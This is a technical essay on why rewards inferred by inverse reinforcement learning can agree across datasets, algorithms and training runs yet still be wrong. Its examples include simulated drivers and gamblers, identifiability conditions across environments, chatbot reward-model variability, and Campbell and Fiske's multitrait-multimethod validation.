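If skill affects only the scale parameter, people who share a reward should have fitted weights with the same ratios, so different ratios are evidence against a shared reward. Drivers B and D, whose ratios are 2 and 0.5, would fail this test given enough trips. The Swait and Louviere test applies the same logic to two surveys. The test no longer works if the model allows personal biases or loose bounds, because any difference in ratios can then be attributed to a difference in skill.

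A demonstrator in the portal grid who ignores 19 of the 20 portals may not know what the portals do, or she may know and dislike being teleported. In the first case, she has the same reward as everyone else but less knowledge. In the second, she has full knowledge but a different reward. If both explanations predict the same route, no statistical method can determine from her recordings which is correct. A researcher who assumes a shared reward will conclude that the demonstrators differ in skill, while one who assumes equal skill will conclude that they want different things.

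The researcher can at least check how much the result depends on the assumption by refitting with weaker and stronger penalties on the personal biases, or with different bounds. If the shared part of the reward ranges from almost none of it to almost all of it while the fits predict held-out behaviour equally well, the researcher can't tell from the recordings how much the demonstrators agree. Finding out would require changing what people know or can do. Someone who starts using a portal after seeing where it leads probably didn't know about it before, whereas someone who still walks past it may well dislike it.

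## Agreement across datasets, training runs and algorithms

Recording a driver on a second road can reveal preferences that more trips on the first road would not. But the rewards inferred from the two roads are harder to compare, because other things have changed besides the road.

Suppose a researcher records the same driver in a city and on a motorway. The driver meets cyclists in the city and lorries on the motorway, where braking takes longer because of the higher speed. The actions available to her may also differ. In the highway task that Kim and colleagues analysed, participants could not control the car for 0.2 seconds during a lane change, but the simulated agents could. If a model ignores such a limit, a researcher can infer a preference from behaviour that the person had no way to change.

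Recording and scaling can also change the estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward one second away keeps 90% of its value if the data have ten steps a second, but 95% if they have five. Two fits with the same discount factor can therefore assume different amounts of patience. Researchers also often divide each feature by its standard deviation in the dataset. If the driver's true weight on speed is 0.1 per metre per second, and speeds have a standard deviation of 5 in the city and 10 on the motorway, the fitted weights are 0.5 and 1. Making the weights sum to 1 doesn't solve this, because each feature has its own conversion factor. (The keystroke study had a similar problem, since a weight of zero meant the average speed of whichever group supplied the data.)

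### A feature that never varies

One true reward can produce very different estimates, even with identical units and unlimited data. Suppose the driver's true weights are 1 for speed and 2 for comfort, and the fitting program chooses between equally good fits by slightly penalizing large weights.

| Dataset | Choices it contains | Fitted speed weight | Fitted comfort weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Speed and comfort vary independently | 1 | 2 |
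| Motorway | All options are equally comfortable | 1 | 0 |
| Country road | The faster option is always more comfortable by the same amount | 1.5 | 1.5 |

On the motorway, comfort adds the same amount to every option and cancels out of the softmax rule. Every comfort weight fits equally well, so the penalty sets the weight to 0. On the country road, the choices determine only the sum of the two weights.

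Each set of weights fits its own dataset perfectly, but the sets give different predictions for new choices. If one city route is faster by one unit and another is more comfortable by one unit, the driver takes the comfortable route 73% of the time. The motorway weights predict 27%, and the country-road weights predict 50%.

Fitting one set of weights to all three datasets gives weights of 1 and 2, which fit each dataset as well as the weights estimated from that dataset alone. The Swait and Louviere test would therefore not reject equal tastes, even though the separate estimates seem to describe three different drivers. Before concluding that a weight has changed, a researcher should check that both datasets contain enough information to estimate it.

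### What a second environment adds

If the reward can be any function of state and action, a dataset that covers every situation still leaves it partly undetermined. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much freedom remains. For someone who follows the softmax rule and allows for noise in her later choices, every reward that explains her policy $\pi$ has the form

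$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the scale parameter, $T$ gives the transition probabilities, and $v$ can assign any number to each state. Behaviour in one environment therefore leaves one free number per state in the reward. A second environment can remove this freedom, because the same reward has to fit the behaviour in both.

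The driver is either behind a lorry or on the open road, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a scale parameter of 1. One candidate reward gives her 2 whenever she decides to move to the open road or stay on it. Another gives her 4 for every step that begins there, whatever she decides. If lane changes always succeed, both rewards predict that she chooses the open road 88% of the time. If only half of her attempts succeed, as might happen in heavy traffic, the first reward still predicts 88%, but the second predicts 79%. The second prediction falls because that reward depends on her being on the open road, and an attempt is now less likely to get her there. Watching her in heavy traffic can therefore show which reward is wrong.

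Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a condition for ruling out all the wrong rewards. Writing the reward in Cao and colleagues' form for each environment and subtracting gives linear equations for the two unknown functions $v$. They determine the reward up to an added constant if and only if

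$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

$T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The rank is the number of independent equations, and it can't reach $2|S|$ because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. For the driver with clear and heavy traffic, the matrix has four columns and rank 3, so the condition holds. Observing two people with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough, even in the same environment.

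The environments have to differ by more than the error in the researcher's estimates of them. By Rolland and colleagues' bound, the researcher can be sure that the condition holds for the driver if the estimated lane-change success rates are within about 6 percentage points of the true rates. If 95% of attempts succeeded on the second road instead of 50%, the estimates would have to be within about half a percentage point.

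The equations also provide a test of whether the driver has the same reward on both roads. Three of her four equations are enough to determine the reward, leaving one as a check. With 100 states and five actions, 301 equations would be left over. If her reward differed between the roads, the leftover equations would usually be inconsistent with the others, although noise in the estimated policies would also cause some inconsistency.

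No number of environments is enough to identify the reward fully if the state includes something the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. A bonus of 10 for rain adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot be inferred from behaviour. Two fitted rewards could give rain different bonuses and still predict the same driving, but the difference would lower the correlation between their raw values.

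### Predicting behaviour in a new place

Predicting how someone would drive in a third city does not require knowing her whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with her behaviour in the first two cities gives the right policy in the third if and only if observing her there would not narrow down the reward any further.

The researchers tested this in a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent around. The wind changes on its own, so they could not fully identify the reward. But after they observed four experts under different wind conditions, the inferred reward gave the right policy under new ones. In a simulated model of a firm's investments, two environments with small productivity shocks were enough to predict behaviour in one where the shocks were at least 15 times as large. When the researchers also specified the three accounting features that made up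 the firm's reward, they could recover the features' weights exactly.

All these experts followed the softmax rule exactly and shared one reward. Real drivers may value different things in different cities, and researchers have to estimate their policies from limited data.

Economists face the same problem when they use preferences estimated under one policy to predict behaviour under another. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high. The researchers estimated preferences from behaviour under those taxes and used the estimates to predict the effects of lower taxes. There are few past examples of lower taxes, which makes such predictions useful but also hard to check.

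Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a model of route choice in Google Maps. Its developers fitted its 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and report that it improved the quality of recommended routes worldwide by 16% to 24%. This is evidence that inferred rewards can be useful on a large scale, but it doesn't show that rewards fitted separately in two cities would agree.

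A researcher could test transfer directly by fitting a reward in one city, using it to predict unseen trips in another, and comparing its errors with those of a reward fitted in the second city. Poor predictions would not necessarily mean that people in the two cities have different tastes, because the motorway weights predict city driving badly even for the same driver.

### Separating the person from the task

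Sometimes a person's goals really do differ between datasets. A driver with a train to catch on Thursday wants to arrive sooner than on Monday, but her attitude to pedestrians may be the same. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write the reward in task $t$ as

$$Y_t = \theta + R_t,$$

where $\theta$ is specific to the person and stays the same across tasks, and $R_t$ is specific to the task. When someone parks a car, for example, $R_t$ might reward getting into the space, while $\theta$ includes not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

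The method requires $R_t$ to be known in advance, because otherwise adding any amount to $\theta$ and subtracting it from every $R_t$ would leave all the totals unchanged. A researcher who doesn't know about the train can't tell whether the driver was in a hurry or had stopped caring about comfort.

If the learning system can choose the tasks, it can find $\theta$ quickly. In each state, it offers the person a choice between staying there forever and moving to a reference state worth 0. If she stays, $\theta + R_t$ is at least 0 in that state, so the system lowers $R_t$ and repeats the choice. Each task halves the range of possible values for every state at once, so seven tasks are enough to estimate values between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. But the method assumes that she always chooses optimally, and after one mistake the search for that state would continue in the wrong half of the range.

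If the system can't choose the tasks, it proposes a policy for each new one, and the person corrects it only when the policy would lose her more than $\epsilon$ in reward. Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps a set of candidates for $\theta$ and acts on the one at the centre. Each correction shrinks the set. With $d$ unknown reward values, the number of corrections is at most proportional to $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$. This bound limits how often the system makes a serious mistake, but doesn't guarantee that it finds $\theta$. If every task is the same, the system can keep repeating the first correction and learn nothing more about the person.

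### Two algorithms on the same recordings

Running different algorithms on the same recordings shows how much the inferred reward depends on the algorithm. Kim and colleagues did this with two public datasets, which record 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. They compared Standard AIRL, which assumes people plan without a limit, with their own State-Conditional AIRL (SC-AIRL), which assumes people add up rewards over a limited number of steps, depending on the situation. The table gives average correlations between the rewards inferred for the same person. The last row uses Spearman's attenuation formula to estimate how closely the algorithms would agree if there were no variation between training runs.

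| Rewards compared | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| SC-AIRL with Standard AIRL | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Two runs of SC-AIRL | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Two runs of Standard AIRL | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| The two algorithms, corrected for run variation | 0.91 | 1.00 |

On the highway, variation between runs is enough to explain why the algorithms don't agree perfectly. On the crossing task, the choice of algorithm seems to make a small additional difference. For 46 of the 52 people, the two algorithms agreed less closely than two runs of SC-AIRL did, and for all 52 they agreed less closely than two runs of Standard AIRL did.

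These correlations cover all five actions, but only in the narrow range of states that people reached, so they provide little evidence about what the rewards would encourage elsewhere. They also use only raw rewards, leaving out the separate shaping term that standard AIRL learns. In one run of the crossing task, this term accounted for about 41% of the variance in AIRL's combined output. A different division between reward and shaping could therefore change the correlation without changing behaviour. The algorithms may also share errors, because they use the same recordings, features and adversarial training.

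The two algorithms inferred similar rewards but differed in how well they predicted behaviour. On unseen crossings, SC-AIRL's most likely action matched the person's 65% of the time, compared with 55% for Standard AIRL. Both algorithms inferred a higher reward for walking forward than for waiting in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, yet people waited more often than they walked forward in six of them. Whether a person steps out now depends on how they plan ahead as well as on the immediate reward for walking forward.

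A measure derived from the model can also be much less stable than the reward. One such measure, the change in how far ahead people plan near another car, reproduced at only 0.17 to 0.28 across the highway runs. Even its group average varied from 0.33 to 1.11 steps, and it was not significantly different from zero in the run with the smallest value.

SC-AIRL first learns the reward and several policies that plan to different depths, then learns how each person switches between the policies. In simulations with fixed policies, the second stage recovered the ranking of people fairly well, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.84, so much of the instability probably comes from relearning the policies. The instability also affects the measure's apparent link with impulsivity. After Kim and colleagues controlled for task score, the correlation was 0.34, 0.18 and 0.37 in the three runs, and the second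 was not significant. When they averaged the measure across the three runs first, the correlation was 0.42.

### Reward models trained more than once

The reward models used to train chatbots are also inferred rewards. Developers usually make them by training a pretrained language model further on people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model only has to predict which answer to a prompt people prefer, so adding the same amount to the scores of all the answers to that prompt doesn't change its predictions. Two reward models can therefore give different raw scores even when they predict all the same choices.

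*Helping or Herding?* (2023) is an early study of how repeatable reward models are. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds, and repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes. On data similar to their training data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

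The reward models disagreed much more when each had to pick the best of 16 new answers. In two of the tasks, models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more, but partly because they shared errors, and they overrated each other's top-scoring answers. When the task was summarising online posts, disagreement grew as the researchers trained a language model to score well on one of the reward models, because its summaries became less like the data the reward models were trained on.

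More recent results also show variation between runs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten reward models that share the same training data and the same frozen language model, Gemma-2B. Only the final part of each model, which produces the score and has about 2,000 parameters, was trained separately. The variance of the models' scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than a harmless constant. Some of the parameters may have varied between models because they had little effect on the fit to the training data. However, the variances are hard to interpret without knowing how much scores normally differ between good and bad answers.

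*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five different random seeds, then five more times with one fixed seed, to separate two causes of variation. The fixed-seed runs show how much results vary because of rounding and other small differences in how the hardware calculates. Across the different seeds, one score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 varied notably, by a reported 0.072. The paper concludes that the random starting point strongly affects how well the model distinguishes between answers of similar quality.

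Changing the seed of the final training stage can't show how much the reward depends on the pretrained model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rate answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for differences in training data.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as what "the greatest thing ever" is. Models based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

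Public reward models differ in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models persisted, and the base models showed the same pattern before any reward training. The test used one-word answers, which is unusual, and the effect may not be the same size for longer ones. But a developer who retrained only a Gemma-based reward model could get nearly the same scores every time and not discover that the preference for "love" came partly from Gemma rather than entirely from the people whose choices the model was meant to learn.

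## When agreement comes from shared assumptions

When nobody knows the true reward, researchers may trust the answer that most methods give. Gleave and colleagues, for example, call larger clusters of similar rewards "more likely to be correct".

Trusting the larger cluster is reasonable if the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose ten methods choose between two candidate rewards for a driver, each has a 70% chance of picking the right one, and they split seven to three. If their mistakes are independent, the odds are about 30 to 1 in favour of the larger cluster. But if the seven are variants of one algorithm and are always right or wrong together, while the other three make their mistakes independently, the seven count as one vote against three. The odds are then about 5 to 1 in favour of the smaller cluster.

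Averaging has the same weakness. Suppose $k$ estimates of a comfort weight each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two estimates correlate at $\rho$. The error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between estimates. If ten estimates each have variance σ² and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average has variance 0.82σ², compared with 0.10σ² if the errors were independent. Adding more estimates cannot bring the variance below 0.80σ².

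The shared part of the error also doesn't show up in the spread of the estimates, because it moves them all in the same direction. The ten estimates would differ from each other with a variance of only 0.2σ². A researcher who calculated a standard error from that spread would get 0.14σ, when the true figure is 0.91σ. The researcher couldn't work out the correlation from the spread either, because ten estimates with a standard deviation of 0.1 could have independent errors of about 0.1, or errors of about 1 that correlate at 0.99.

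### More data and the same mistake

If the errors come from a wrong model, more data makes the estimates agree more closely but doesn't remove the errors. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) is the standard analysis.

Many IRL methods pick the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. Let $g(y)$ be the true probability of choice $y$, and $f(y|\theta)$ the probability that the model gives it when the reward has parameters $\theta$. With unlimited data, the method picks the $\theta$ that minimizes

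$$D(g\,\|\,f_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[\log g(y) - \log f(y|\theta)\right].$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the real choice probabilities. Hansen (2019) calls the value that minimizes it the pseudo-true value. According to lecture notes from Stanford University, the main condition for estimates to converge to this value is that the minimum is unique.

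As the sample grows, the estimate converges to the pseudo-true value, which is the true value if the model is correct. Otherwise it is, as Shalizi puts it in a book review, the best approximation to the truth. Here that means the best approximation to people's choices, and the reward that gives it under a wrong model can be far from what they value. If two laboratories use the same wrong model on separate samples from one population, their estimates will get closer to each other as the samples grow, and their confidence intervals will shrink around the same wrong number.

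White also found that standard tests, including the likelihood-ratio test, are invalid when the model is misspecified. The Swait and Louviere test is a likelihood-ratio test, so a wrong choice model can make it reject the hypothesis of equal tastes too often or too rarely.

Golden (2019) notes that many regression models recover the true parameters, even if they are wrong in other ways, as long as they get the average response right for each set of predictors. In a choice between two options, the average response is the probability of choosing one of them. A logit model can therefore wrongly treat a person's answers as independent of each other and still recover her weights, but this isn't guaranteed if it gets the choice probabilities wrong.

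### A distaste that nobody has

Suppose many people choose between a sure 3 and a gamble with a prize of 10. The chance of winning is 50%, but they all believe it is 20%. None of them likes or dislikes gambling in itself, so they value the gamble at 2, which is 1 less than the sure amount. With a scale parameter of 1, the log-odds of gambling (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of gambling to the probability of declining) are −1, so people gamble 27% of the time.

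An analyst knows the true odds and assumes that everyone else does too. She values the gamble at 5 and adds a weight $d$ for gambling itself, which is negative if people dislike it. Her model's log-odds are

$$5 + d - 3 = 2 + d,$$

and they equal −1 only if $d$ is −3. She infers a strong distaste for gambling from every demonstrator, though none of them has any.

Her result is very stable. With 100 choices per person, 95% of the individual estimates fall between about −3.44 and −2.56, and with 10,000 choices between −3.04 and −2.96. She would get the same answer next week or in another city, and any other algorithm that assumed correct beliefs would also produce it. If the believed chance varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the inferred distaste would vary with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 choices per session and steady beliefs, the retest ICC of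 the inferred distaste would be about 0.93, so the differences between people would look highly reliable even though the distaste doesn't exist.

A machine that combines the mistaken inferred reward with the true odds calculates that the gamble is worth 2, so it always takes the sure 3. This leaves people worse off by an average of 2 each time. If they learned the true odds, they would gamble 88% of the time.

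More varied choices would help the analyst notice a problem. If the prize were 20, people would gamble 73% of the time, but a distaste of −3 predicts 98%. She might then conclude that people value money they win only 40% as much as money they simply receive. This is also false, but it would fit their choices perfectly for any prize and any sure amount. To tell a belief from a taste, she could ask people what they think the odds are, or tell them the true odds and see whether they start to gamble.

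### Any reward fits with some way of planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general this problem is. They model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and includes all the person's beliefs and biases. The researcher observes only the policy, $p(R)$.

For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. More recordings of the same situations don't help, since this result holds even when the researcher knows the policy perfectly. More environments don't necessarily help either. Rolland and colleagues could identify the reward from two environments only because they assumed the softmax rule.

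An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they argue that several absurd explanations are among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what the person does | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
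| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Each of these explanations is barely longer than a description of the behaviour, and none can be much shorter, because an explanation has to generate the behaviour. A realistic account of human biases would be longer. Even if the researcher found that account, reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner would give another of about the same length that fits the behaviour equally well. For example, a driver who likes comfort and plans sensibly behaves exactly like one who hates comfort and always plans for the opposite of what she wants.

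Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument depends on the programming language, since a language could be designed to make the realistic account very short. The argument also doesn't make the absurd explanations believable. Nobody thinks that drivers secretly hate comfort, but the reason for rejecting that idea comes from outside the recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such reasons normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

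Standard IRL methods all assume that people roughly pursue what they want. This assumption is reasonable, but agreement between the methods is not evidence for it, because the methods would agree even if it were false.

### Which errors in the choice model are harmless

Researchers usually assume a specific model of how people choose, so it matters how wrong that model can be. Skalse and Abate show that if the inferred reward must rank all policies as the true reward does, the softmax rule can have the wrong scale parameter but no other error. The scale may even depend on what the person wants. A model of perfectly optimal behaviour can have no errors.

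Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, relax the requirement by allowing a small STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one. Inference with the softmax rule then also succeeds when the behaviour matches that of a softmax chooser with a slightly different reward. It fails for the gamblers, whose behaviour matches that of softmax choosers with a very different reward. Their true reward ranks gambling above the sure amount, the inferred one ranks it below, and the distance between the two is the largest possible.

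They also prove that under any continuous choice model, including softmax, a small error in predicted behaviour can come with a large error in the inferred reward. This can happen when someone is nearly indifferent between two options. Under softmax, a driver who values the fast lane 0.01 more than the slow one picks it 50.25% of the time. If a habit lowered this to 49.75%, the analyst would infer the opposite preference. Under STARC, this is a complete reversal, but acting on it would reduce her reward by only 0.01 per choice, so the theorem is less alarming for a researcher who cares about absolute losses.

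Their result about the discount factor is more surprising. If the assumed factor differs at all from the person's own, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is even roughly right. Take the driver who gets 2 for every step that ends on the open road, and suppose her discount factor is 0.5 but the analyst assumes 0.6. The correct reward still explains her behaviour perfectly. But so does any version of it shaped with a factor of 0.6, such as this one, which uses a potential of −100 for the open road and 0 for the lorry:

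| Step | Correct reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry to lorry | 0 | 0 |
| Lorry to open road | 2 | −58 |
| Open road to lorry | 0 | 100 |
| Open road to open road | 2 | 42 |

With a discount factor of 0.6, the rewards in both columns make the open road the best choice from either state. With her real factor of 0.5, the shaped reward makes it best to drop behind the lorry and stay there. With a larger potential, a smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors in the transition probabilities.

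These are worst cases, and a fitting program that penalizes large numbers would be unlikely to return −58 and 100. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the negative results, provided the set still contains the true reward. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of speed and comfort is one such restriction.

### When a small error does limited damage

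Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach more hopeful conclusions, but they begin with a negative result for continuous actions, such as how hard to brake. For any dataset and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

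Hong and colleagues deliberately designed their construction to mislead the analyst. In one example, a person is far more likely to choose actions within a tiny interval around the recorded one, but only if her reward parameter is close to 0. The interval is so narrow that her overall behaviour barely changes. The recorded action is then strong evidence for a parameter near 0, but the analyst's model omits this quirk, so the analyst infers a different value. They consider such people unlikely to exist, because the quirk has to match the dataset exactly.

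They then prove a bound for better-behaved models. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ the person's real policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one. If both policies are strongly log-concave, which roughly means that the log-probability of each action curves downwards in the parameters by at least a constant $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\right].$$

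The right-hand side averages the KL divergence over the situations the person encounters. The bound is on the squared error, so the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error itself.

For the gamblers, with possible distastes from −3 to 0, $c$ is about 0.018 and the divergence is about 1.01. The bound allows an error of up to 10.7, although the whole range is only 3 wide and the actual error is 3. If people believed the chance of winning was 45% instead of 20%, the inferred distaste would be only −0.5, so a small error in the model would cause a small error in the reward. But demonstrators would agree about as closely on −0.5 as on −3, so the analyst can't tell from their agreement whether the error is small or large.

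Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results from false beliefs about transitions or from short-sightedness, and both bounds grow in proportion to the bias. Their result differs from Skalse and Abate's on discount factors because they assume that only one reward fits the behaviour best, which rules out the freedom to add shaping. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds in practice, and that log-concavity is hard to interpret. Both objections are fair for a neural network that can represent almost any reward, but they are weaker for a reward with two or three weights and data that determine them all.

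The experiments by Hong and colleagues all used very simple rewards. The only unknown was the value of the goal in three grid worlds, and the position of the landing pad in a spacecraft-landing game. In the grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

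Ten people also played the landing game, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. An analyst who assumed skilled flying would probably infer that the pad was closer to the middle than it was, and data from more players with the same weakness would only reinforce the mistake. The error shrank as the researchers mixed more of the imitation policy into the assumed model of the players. That is encouraging, but a model built partly from the players' own behaviour was likely to explain it better.

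In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated more kinds of bias, including optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. Treating biased people as softmax choosers sometimes gave worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour. In one grid world, a person who plans only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because she doesn't see the larger one further away. Fitting a softmax model to her choices makes the nearby reward look almost as good as the larger one, and data from every short-sighted demonstrator supports the same wrong conclusion.

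Assuming the right type of bias was often enough, even if the assumed strength was wrong. Chan and colleagues used simulations instead of asking people what they value, because researchers with wrong assumptions about how people report their values would not discover the mistake.

### Other assumptions that fits share

When a reward model omits a feature, demonstrators can appear to agree on a weight that none of them has. Suppose commuters value being on time at 2 and don't care about speed, and on every recorded weekday trip the faster option arrives on time and the slower one doesn't. If speed is coded as 1 for the faster option and 0 for the slower one, a model without punctuality gives every commuter a speed weight of 2. More weekday trips would give the same weight, but Sunday drives with no deadline would give a weight of 0.

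The discount factor can bias even a single weight. Suppose drivers are indifferent about making an uncomfortable manoeuvre that lowers their reward by 1 now and brings a benefit ten steps later. If their discount factor is 0.9, the benefit must be worth 2.87 to them. An analyst who assumes 0.99 infers the same underestimate, 1.11, for every driver.

Regularisation, which penalises large weights, produces agreement where the data don't determine the weights. On the motorway where all options were equally comfortable, it set the comfort weight to 0, as it would for every driver, much as a shared prior creates a false consensus in a hierarchical model. The researcher's definition of the actions can also change the result. In Bondade's keystroke study, the choice between bins and sampled flight times reversed the sign of the weight's correlation with symptoms. When algorithms use the same recordings,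 any chance peculiarity in those recordings affects all of them, which adds another shared error.

### Comparing traits across methods

Psychologists had a similar problem with tests that agreed because they used the same format. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between measurements of a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, whereas validity requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Methods can be more or less independent, so reliability and validity lie on a continuum. Retraining a program with a new random seed is close to the reliability end, and comparing SC-AIRL with Standard AIRL on the same recordings is only slightly closer to validity.

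Their remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate all the measures. One of their examples is a 1934 study that assessed schoolchildren using ratings by other pupils and a word-association test. The table shows two of the traits, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Courtesy, ratings | Honesty, ratings | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
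| Courtesy, ratings | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, ratings | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The pupils' ratings are reliable, but their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74. Rated courtesy correlates at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test, slightly less than rated honesty does (0.14). The ratings therefore seem to reflect mainly a general opinion of each child. The word test's low reliability limits the correlations between the two methods, but correcting for unreliability raises the 0.13 only to about 0.27, while the 0.74 rises to 0.91.

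Campbell and Fiske argue that measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially, and more highly than measures of different traits, even when the different traits are measured by the same method. The traits should also relate to each other in the same way under every method. Campbell and Fiske found that real data often fail these tests. In a study of animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when researchers measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as the wheel's retest reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.92. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box.

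For a driver, the traits could be the weights on speed and comfort, and the methods could be IRL from recorded trips and a choice experiment about hypothetical routes. If the weights were left raw, their shared scale parameter would raise the correlation between the two traits within a method, as the general opinion of each child did.

The comparison between different traits would also expose the false distaste for gambling. If the analyst asked people what they believed about the odds, and they reported their beliefs accurately, their answers would correlate at about 0.97 with the inferred weight, provided beliefs varied as before. A weight so closely related to beliefs is unlikely to be a taste. Asking people directly also introduces distortions, but they differ from those of a model that assumes correct beliefs.

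### How much agreement is worth

Agreement still has some value, because getting the same reward after refitting to new data makes it less likely that the result was due to noise.

Suppose an inferred reward has a 40% chance of being roughly right, a 30% chance of being wrong because of noise and a 30% chance of being wrong because of a false assumption. A refit with the same method to new data agrees 90% of the time if the reward is right or the assumption is false, and 10% of the time if noise was to blame. A method that replaces the doubtful assumption agrees 90% of the time if the reward is right, 10% if noise was to blame and 20% if the assumption is false. The probabilities then change as follows (all the inputs are invented):

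| | Before | Refit disagrees | Refit agrees | Refit and different method agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly right | 40% | 12% | 55% | 85% |
| Wrong because of noise | 30% | 79% | 5% | 1% |
| Wrong because of the assumption | 30% | 9% | 41% | 14% |

Disagreement lowers the chance that the reward is right much more than agreement raises it. Further refits with the same method could never raise the chance above 57%, because they can't distinguish a right answer from a shared mistake. One agreeing method with a different assumption raises it to 85% if that method would reproduce the mistake 20% of the time, but only to 60% if it would do so 80% of the time. The number of agreeing methods doesn't show which case applies, so the researcher has to judge from what the methods assume.

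The theory helps to decide which assumptions to vary. Changing the scale parameter is a poor test, because an error in it does not change the ranking of policies. Beliefs about the environment and the discount factor are better candidates, since errors in either can badly distort the inferred reward. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest trying different types of bias before fine-tuning the strength of one. The features, the penalty on large weights and the definition of the actions are also worth varying, ideally with new recordings.

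The analyst could refit the model with different values of $q$, the gamblers' believed chance of winning. The inferred weight on gambling is $2 - 10q$, which is 0 at 20%, −3 at 50% and −6 at 80%. All these fits predict the recorded choices equally well, so the data support a distaste for gambling only if the gamblers believed their chance of winning was above 20%. The analyst could learn more by asking the gamblers what they thought their odds were than by running more algorithms that all assume 50%.
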